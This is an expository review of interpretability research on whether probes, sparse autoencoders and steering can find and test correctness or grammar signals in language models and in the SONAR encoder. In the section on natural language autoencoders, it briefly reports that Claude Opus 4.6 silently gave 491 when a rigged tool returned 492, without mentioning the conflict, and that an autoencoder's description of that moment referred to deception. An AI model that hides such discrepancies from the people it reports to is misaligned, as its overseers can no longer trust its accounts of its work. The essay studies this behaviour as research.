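An SAE's features are unlabeled, so researchers need examples labeled correct or incorrect to choose one that tracks correctness. With thousands of features to choose from, the best one can score well by chance. On 100 correct and 100 incorrect examples, the AUC of a feature unrelated to correctness varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 16,000 independent features of this kind would score about 0.66 on those examples and about 0.5 on new ones.

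Choosing one of 16,000 features still requires only about 14 bits of information from the labels (log2 16,000), far less than fitting a probe on the raw activations, which involves learning thousands of weights. A single feature that does well on new examples is therefore good evidence that the direction existed before anyone supplied labels. The inheritance problem remains, because the direction may have come from the language model.

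In their study of known and unknown names, Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. Each feature's score was the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for films. This is good evidence of a general signal for familiarity, but not for correctness, because a sentence about a familiar person can still be false.

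In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched the SAEs of the untuned Gemma 2 2B for features that predict whether the model is about to write a correct program. They used a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python problems and read the features at the last token of the prompt. They used half the problems to choose features and reserved 40% for the analysis.

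They report that one feature reliably predicts errors, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong programs that get flagged). It can be high for an alarm that hardly discriminates, if most programs are wrong. Several percentages in the paper fit a test set of 116 correct and 272 incorrect programs, which would make about 70% of them wrong. Flagging every program would then give

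F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) ≈ 0.824

The feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, so it flagged about 98% of all programs as incorrect and did no better on F1 than flagging them all. Its F1 rose to 0.986 when the model wrote its programs with more randomness. Tahimic and Cheng take this as a sign of robustness, but F1 could also rise because more programs fail. The AUC, which does not depend on how many programs are wrong, was only about 0.6 for both this feature and the one that best predicted correct programs.

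The error feature was associated with tokens such as "None" and with some foreign words, and the other feature with formatting. Both features concern the answer the model is about to give, so even a strong result would not have shown that the model, or its SAE, can recognise broken code in its input.

### An autoencoder whose code is English

Anthropic has built an autoencoder in which correctness can be checked without a probe, because its bottleneck is a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs z about it. The second reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Both learn from the same error:

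loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

The first copy learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers report reconstruction quality as the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

The text autoencoder had a good deal of indirect supervision in addition to its training for reconstruction. The first copy wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and training for reconstruction raised that to 60–80%. The researchers also added a penalty to keep the descriptions readable.

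As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for recovering facts about the context or predicting the model's behaviour, though some gains were small. On one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. But the descriptions made false claims about the text the model had read at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training, and their writing got steadily worse.

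The training objective barely penalizes a false detail if the second copy turns it into nearly the same vector as the true one. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular source that the text did not include, though the source was related to the right subject.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much truth matters for reconstruction by deleting one claim at a time. Removing a true claim increased reconstruction error more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim increased it more than removing an unrelated one. Reconstruction seems to favour true statements about the context, but the differences were noisy and evidently too weak to reduce the false claims during training. The truth labels came from another language model and were sometimes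 wrong.

These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model thinks are harder to verify. In one example, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's description at that token referred to deception and something being incorrect. A separate analysis of the network supported the view that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, but this does not confirm that it registered the discrepancy. If it did, the autoencoder inherited that signal from Opus.

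## Is the signal used, and does it hold on new data?

A high probe score can support several claims about a network, and some need much more evidence than others. The table lists four, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property | Accuracy above chance on held-out examples, without leakage |
| The property is easy to decode | A simple probe succeeds with few examples and beats surface baselines and control tasks |
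| The same direction works on new kinds of data | The fitted weights still work, without retraining, on different errors or texts from another source |
| The network uses the property | Changing the property in the representation changes the output as predicted, and more than an equally large random change does |

Nellessen's results for grammar and code support the first claim if his test sets were sound. They only partly support the second, because he used a linear probe but few baselines. His results on transfer between languages are relevant to the third, and he did not test the fourth. The order of these claims is only approximate, since a network could use a direction that works on just one kind of data.

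### Encoders keep properties they do not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on an entailment task. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained a comparison encoder on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs, froze both encoders, and probed them for tense.

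For a recurrent encoder that averages its states, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was practically the same whether or not the encoder needed tense for its training task. Results were similar when probes tested whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

Most of the signal came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full entailment data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. The past-tense and ordinary versions were again within a point of each other.

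They also trained a network on an artificial task: deciding whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They then inserted a c into half of the strings at random. A probe could tell which strings contained a c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders kept less of this irrelevant information. SONAR's vector appears to have more capacity than short sentences need, so it could easily hold some properties that its decoder ignores.

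Unlike an entailment model, an autoencoder has to preserve the text, because its decoder must reproduce it. But it doesn't need a separate record of facts that follow from the text, such as whether the words are in a grammatical order. To show that SONAR uses correctness, a researcher would have to show that the decoder responds to such a record, and not just to the words and their positions.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

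One way to test for use is to delete the property and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by fitting a linear probe and removing the direction it reads from every vector:

z′ = z − [(w·z) / (w·w)] × w

After this step, w·z′ is zero for every text, so that probe can no longer separate the classes. Another probe may still detect the property along a different direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to the last part of the network. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

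They ran the test on BERT and measured how often it predicted the right word. Without any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time. The other results, in per cent, were:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
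| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech matters to BERT's predictions, since removing information about it did far more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to detect with a probe, but removing information about them slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to show much about the relationship in general.

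The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct relations back to the network and retrained its last layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information as well.

The 94% baseline is high because BERT could see the word it was predicting, which makes the task close to copying. With the words hidden, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So information about phrase boundaries appears to be useless for copying a word but slightly useful for filling one in. Results on SONAR could also depend on the task, because its decoder might use a record of grammaticality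 when translating but not when copying.

The same procedure would directly test Nellessen's decoder efficiency hypothesis. If the vector signals irregular text to the decoder, removing the grammar direction should degrade the decoder's copies of jumbled sentences more than its copies of ordinary ones. Removing random directions should not produce this difference.

### Moving a SONAR embedding along the grammar direction

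The other way to test for use is to strengthen or reverse the property and decode the result, which researchers call steering. If w contains the grammar probe's weights, r is a random vector and α is the length of the step, then

along the grammar direction: z′ = z + α × w / ‖w‖

along a random direction: z″ = z + α × r / ‖r‖

Both edits move the embedding by the same distance, and a negative α moves it towards "ungrammatical". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) earlier added random noise to SONAR vectors and decoded them, using a standard deviation of about 0.001 in each of the 1,024 entries. Such noise has length 0.001 × √1,024 = 0.032, so the matching step along the grammar direction would have α = 0.032.

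Suppose we move the representation of "The dog chased the ball" in the "ungrammatical" direction. If the decoder uses this direction as a signal of grammaticality, the output should keep the words but lose their order more often than after random steps. If the topic or length changes instead, the direction encodes something other than grammar. If the output changes only after steps so long that a random direction also breaks it, there is no evidence from this test that the decoder uses the signal.

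Starting from a jumbled sentence and moving towards "grammatical" would be less informative. SONAR's decoder seems biased towards valid text, so it may produce ordinary English after any edit that blurs the encoded word order, whatever the edit's direction. Moving towards "ungrammatical" avoids this problem because the decoder's bias makes the predicted result less likely.

Random directions are also a rather weak control. In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with any given direction, so only about 3% of a random step is along any one direction the decoder responds to. Almost any direction fitted to real embeddings could beat this control. A stronger control would use directions fitted to other properties of grammatical sentences, such as their topic, or to randomly assigned labels.

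One SONAR entry tracks text length closely, and *SPARTA* found an average absolute correlation with length of 0.20 across 100 randomly chosen entries. A step along a fitted direction can therefore easily change how much text the decoder writes. If the broken functions in Nellessen's data were longer than the working ones, a step towards "working" might shorten a function by dropping its faulty line, which would look like a repair.

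There appears to be no published steering test of this kind on SONAR's grammar direction, but the companion study to Nellessen's tried similar edits. English and Spanish embeddings separated clearly on a PCA plot, but shifting an English embedding by the small vector between the two languages did not change the decoded text. The source language was therefore readable from the embedding, but the decoder did not use it. The study's author suspects that it could still matter for sentences the study did not test, such as idioms.

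Other edits did change the output. Adding the difference between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog", each surrounded by underscores, turned "dog a bit dog b" into "cat a bit cat b". With a slightly different vector, only the second "dog" changed. The failed edit described earlier was meant to replace the verb "bit" with the noun "apple", but it produced "dog a likes dog b".

This suggests that the decoder encodes some grammar, but the evidence is thin because it appears to rest on one example, and "dog a likes dog b" is hardly valid English either. The write-up also describes subtracting the "apple" embedding from the "bit" one, which would push the sentence away from "apple". This is probably a slip in the description, but if the edit was done that way, its failure to produce "apple" isn't evidence about which sentences the decoder tends to produce.

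Allesiardo and colleagues also tried to correct failed decodings by editing the entries of the SONAR embedding that signal them. SONAR could copy a false sum perfectly and fail on a long but flawless sentence, so a decoding failure is different from an incorrect input. The two may still be correlated, because a jumbled sentence is probably harder to decode than an ordinary one. A grammar probe could then succeed by detecting how hard a sentence is to decode. Comparing grammatical and jumbled sentences that SONAR copies equally well would be one way to check this.

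### Steering code models towards correct programs

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a full steering test of correctness in models that write code. It studies six diffusion language models, which start from a partly masked text and repeatedly update the masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Filling in masked text is a form of denoising, so their training is closer to SONAR's than that of most language models. However, the correctness labels are for programs the models write, not programs they read.

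The probe's direction was the average activation for programs that passed their tests minus the average for those that failed. The researchers compared only programs written for the same task, so that the probe couldn't rely on task difficulty. The best layer in each model reached an AUC between about 0.68 and 0.82. The direction also distinguished passing from failing versions of programs after small edits, such as replacing "<" with "<=", with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets of edited programs, so general style probably doesn't explain the whole signal.

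They then asked whether the probe added anything to the model's own confidence, measured from its token probabilities. Neither had a consistent advantage. On DiffuCoder, one of the diffusion models, the probe's AUC was 0.842 and the best confidence score's was 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe's AUC was 0.677 and confidence's was 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 95 programs for 19 tasks, and the researchers chose the probe's layer on the same data, which favours the probe.

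For steering, they added the probe direction to DiffuCoder's activations while it wrote new programs and measured the share that passed:

| Edit | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions of equal length (average of ten) | 42.9% |
| Towards "passing" | 38.8% |
| Towards "failing" | 29.8% |

In a follow-up on 30 tasks, the unedited model solved 15, pushing it towards "passing" gave 14, and pushing it towards "failing" gave 5.

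The direction evidently matters for writing code, since random steps of the same length did almost no harm. But moving along it doesn't simply turn bad code into good code. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general correctness signal is too coarse to repair a program, because one failing program needs a different loop condition and another needs a different algorithm. The same could be true of SONAR. A direction can separate working from broken functions without specifying which line to change, so a failed repair would not prove that the decoder ignores the direction.

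### From one kind of error to another

Nellessen trained his grammar probe on jumbled sentences. If it reads grammaticality in general, it should also react to a sentence with a single wrong verb ending. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, ran this kind of test on five other encoders. They damaged ordinary sentences in four ways:

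| Change | "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike" becomes |
|---|---|
| Noun and modifier swapped | A man wearing a scarf yellow rides a bike |
| Verb and object swapped | A man wearing a yellow scarf a bike rides |
| Subject and object nouns swapped | A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man |
| Verb disagrees with subject | A man wearing a yellow scarf ride a bike |

Each sentence and its damaged version stayed on the same side of the train-test split. A baseline that averages word vectors scored exactly at chance on the three reordering tasks, so the words alone did not distinguish original sentences from damaged ones.

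For most of the encoders, a probe trained and tested on the same kind of damage could detect it to some extent. When tested on a different kind, probes on the three recurrent encoders mostly fell to about chance, because they had learned to spot particular faults, such as a modifier after its noun, rather than errors in general. Probes on BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, also lost accuracy but still did better than chance across all four kinds. Wu and Ettinger conclude that these two encoders may represent a general signal that something is odd, along with cruder cues about word position.

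BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so this result is consistent with the idea that learning to restore damaged text produces a general signal for errors. But the training objective may not be the cause, because BERT and RoBERTa also had a newer architecture and far more training data than the recurrent encoders. Running the same four tests on SONAR would be simple, and we would learn more from them about what Nellessen's direction represents than from another high score on jumbled sentences.

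### Code correctness on new benchmarks and languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* is the most detailed test of transfer for code. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem and then judged them. The researchers trained probes on the hidden state from which a model gives its verdict, then tested the probes on another benchmark or on the same kind of problem in another programming language. The LiveCodeBench benchmark contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that call software libraries. The AUCs below are for predicting whether a program is correct. "Confidence" is the probability the model gave to the answer "yes".

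| Model and method | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.696 | 0.691 |

Much of the drop between benchmarks comes from the difficulty of BigCodeBench. A Qwen probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688 there, 0.03 more than the transferred probe. Changing the language is a better test of whether the direction generalizes, and it removed most of the probe's lead over confidence for Qwen and all of it for gpt-oss.

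Probes that predict whether the model's verdict was right transferred much less well. Qwen's probe scored 0.699 on LiveCodeBench but only 0.480 on BigCodeBench, which is no better than guessing.

A further problem is that an AUC over many problems can be high even when the probe cannot distinguish a good program from a bad one. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%, and a probe recognizes only which problem it is looking at. Then

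AUC = (0.9 × 0.9) + ½ × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.90

The first term covers pairs in which the correct program comes from the easy problem and the incorrect one from the hard problem. The second covers ties. This probe would have an AUC of 0.5 on pairs of programs for the same problem.

Qwen's results look a lot like this example. Across problems in the same programming language, the probe had an AUC of 0.886, but among programs for the same problem it had only 0.553. A probe that read the hidden state before the model had written any code did just as well across problems (0.891), evidently by predicting how hard the problem was. The gpt-oss probe could rank programs for the same problem, with an AUC of 0.772, but its AUC fell to 0.609 in a new language.

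Nellessen's code probe may likewise have recognized what a function does, and comparing working and broken functions with the same purpose would reveal this.

The study also tested whether correctness is easier to predict from the directions that control a model's verdict. The researchers searched for six directions in the hidden state along which copying the values from one example to another also transferred the verdict. For Qwen, a probe restricted to these directions predicted whether the verdict was right in a new language with an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Probes restricted to random sets of six directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61.

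In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six values produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on those values scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than random directions. The values controlled whether the model answered "yes" or "no" without indicating whether the answer was right. The steering test on SONAR has the same limit. If a step along the grammar direction scrambled the output, that would show that the direction affects word order, but not that the encoder computes whether a sentence is grammatical. An edit can also act through parts of the network that do not normally respond to that direction.

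### A probe for failure that cannot find the failing step

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can do more than predict that an answer is wrong. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. For each wrong solution, they had the model continue several times from each of many points in the reasoning. Some solutions had no realistic chance of success from the start. In others, the model could still reach the right answer from every point. In the rest, it could reach the right answer only until one particular step.

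A probe trained on hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The hidden states therefore improved prediction slightly, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful improvement.

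The probe's errors depended on the kind of failure. For the larger model, it rated 81% of the solutions ruined by one step as probably correct, but 47% of those that remained recoverable. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, used the same hidden states and ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, the result shows that one set of vectors can support several directions that can each be called "correctness", and the training examples help determine which one a researcher finds.

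They also trained a probe to locate the step that ruined a solution, and compared it with a rule that always picks a step about the same fraction of the way through. These steps tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through the smaller model's solutions. On 2,289 solutions from that model, the probe failed to beat the rule in all ten training runs.

Subhnil and colleagues do not conclude that the information is absent. For about half of the solutions, they had read the last step's hidden state from a position in an earlier step. They consider noisy labels the more serious problem, because the labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point. If each continuation from some point has a one-in-five chance of success, eight continuations will all fail 17% of the time. An average of several probes also beat the length rule in one of two training set-ups, which suggests that the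 hidden states contain some information about the failing step.

### What the failed chess probe shows

Nellessen's probes found no record of the chess board in SONAR's vector. The board may have been absent, or present in a form that the probes or labels missed. Research on the board game Othello shows how this can happen.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small GPT-style network to predict legal Othello moves from the moves so far, without showing it the board. They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear ones were highly accurate. Editing the activations to represent a different board could also change the moves the network predicted, so the network was using the board information in them.

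The linear probes had failed because of the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes could then recover the board state, and simple vector arithmetic along the probes' directions controlled the network's moves. The relative labels suit the task because, with them, the same rules apply whichever player is about to move.

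An example shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Suppose the network encodes whose turn it is along one direction and who owns the disc along another.

| Turn | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

These four cases form the corners of a square, with the black discs at opposite corners. As in the earlier example with four points, no straight line can separate the black discs from the white ones. If the cases are equally common, a linear probe for colour gets at most 75% right, while a linear probe for ownership on the same network can be perfect.

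Later work supports the finding. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), editing a linear record of the board also affected the predicted moves at certain layers, starting about halfway through the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. But all of these networks learned to predict moves, not to copy them.

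The Othello case also shows that a failed probe doesn't always mean the network ignores a property. Elazar and colleagues argue that a network cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance, and Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result may be more meaningful than a positive one. Both points assume that the probe can read the form in which the network stores the property. A linear probe's poor performance on the colour of Othello discs would have been weak evidence that the network ignored the board.

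For chess, the easiest check is to change the labels. The probe could predict whether the player about to move has a queen, instead of whether White still has one. This would help only if some games in the data stop on White's turn and others on Black's, because otherwise the two sets of labels carry the same information.

A nonlinear probe is another option, but it has more capacity to work out the position from a record of the moves, so it would need a control such as Jin and Rinard's altered meanings, with labels from a game where some pieces follow different rules.

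Averaging SONAR's token vectors could also hide the board position. The Othello probes read the activation at each move, just after the network had processed that position. Even if SONAR's encoder tracked the game, averaging would mix the final position with every earlier one. Probing the token vectors before averaging would test this directly.

A null result means little unless the same set-up could have detected a signal. With 100 test games and a majority class of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a probe with a true accuracy of 75% could easily score no better than the majority baseline. A larger test set would fix this. A probe for something stated in the text, such as whether a queen ever moved, would test whether the embedding preserves enough of the game. If that probe succeeded and the relabelled, nonlinear and token-level probes all failed, the most likely explanation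 would be that the signal is absent.
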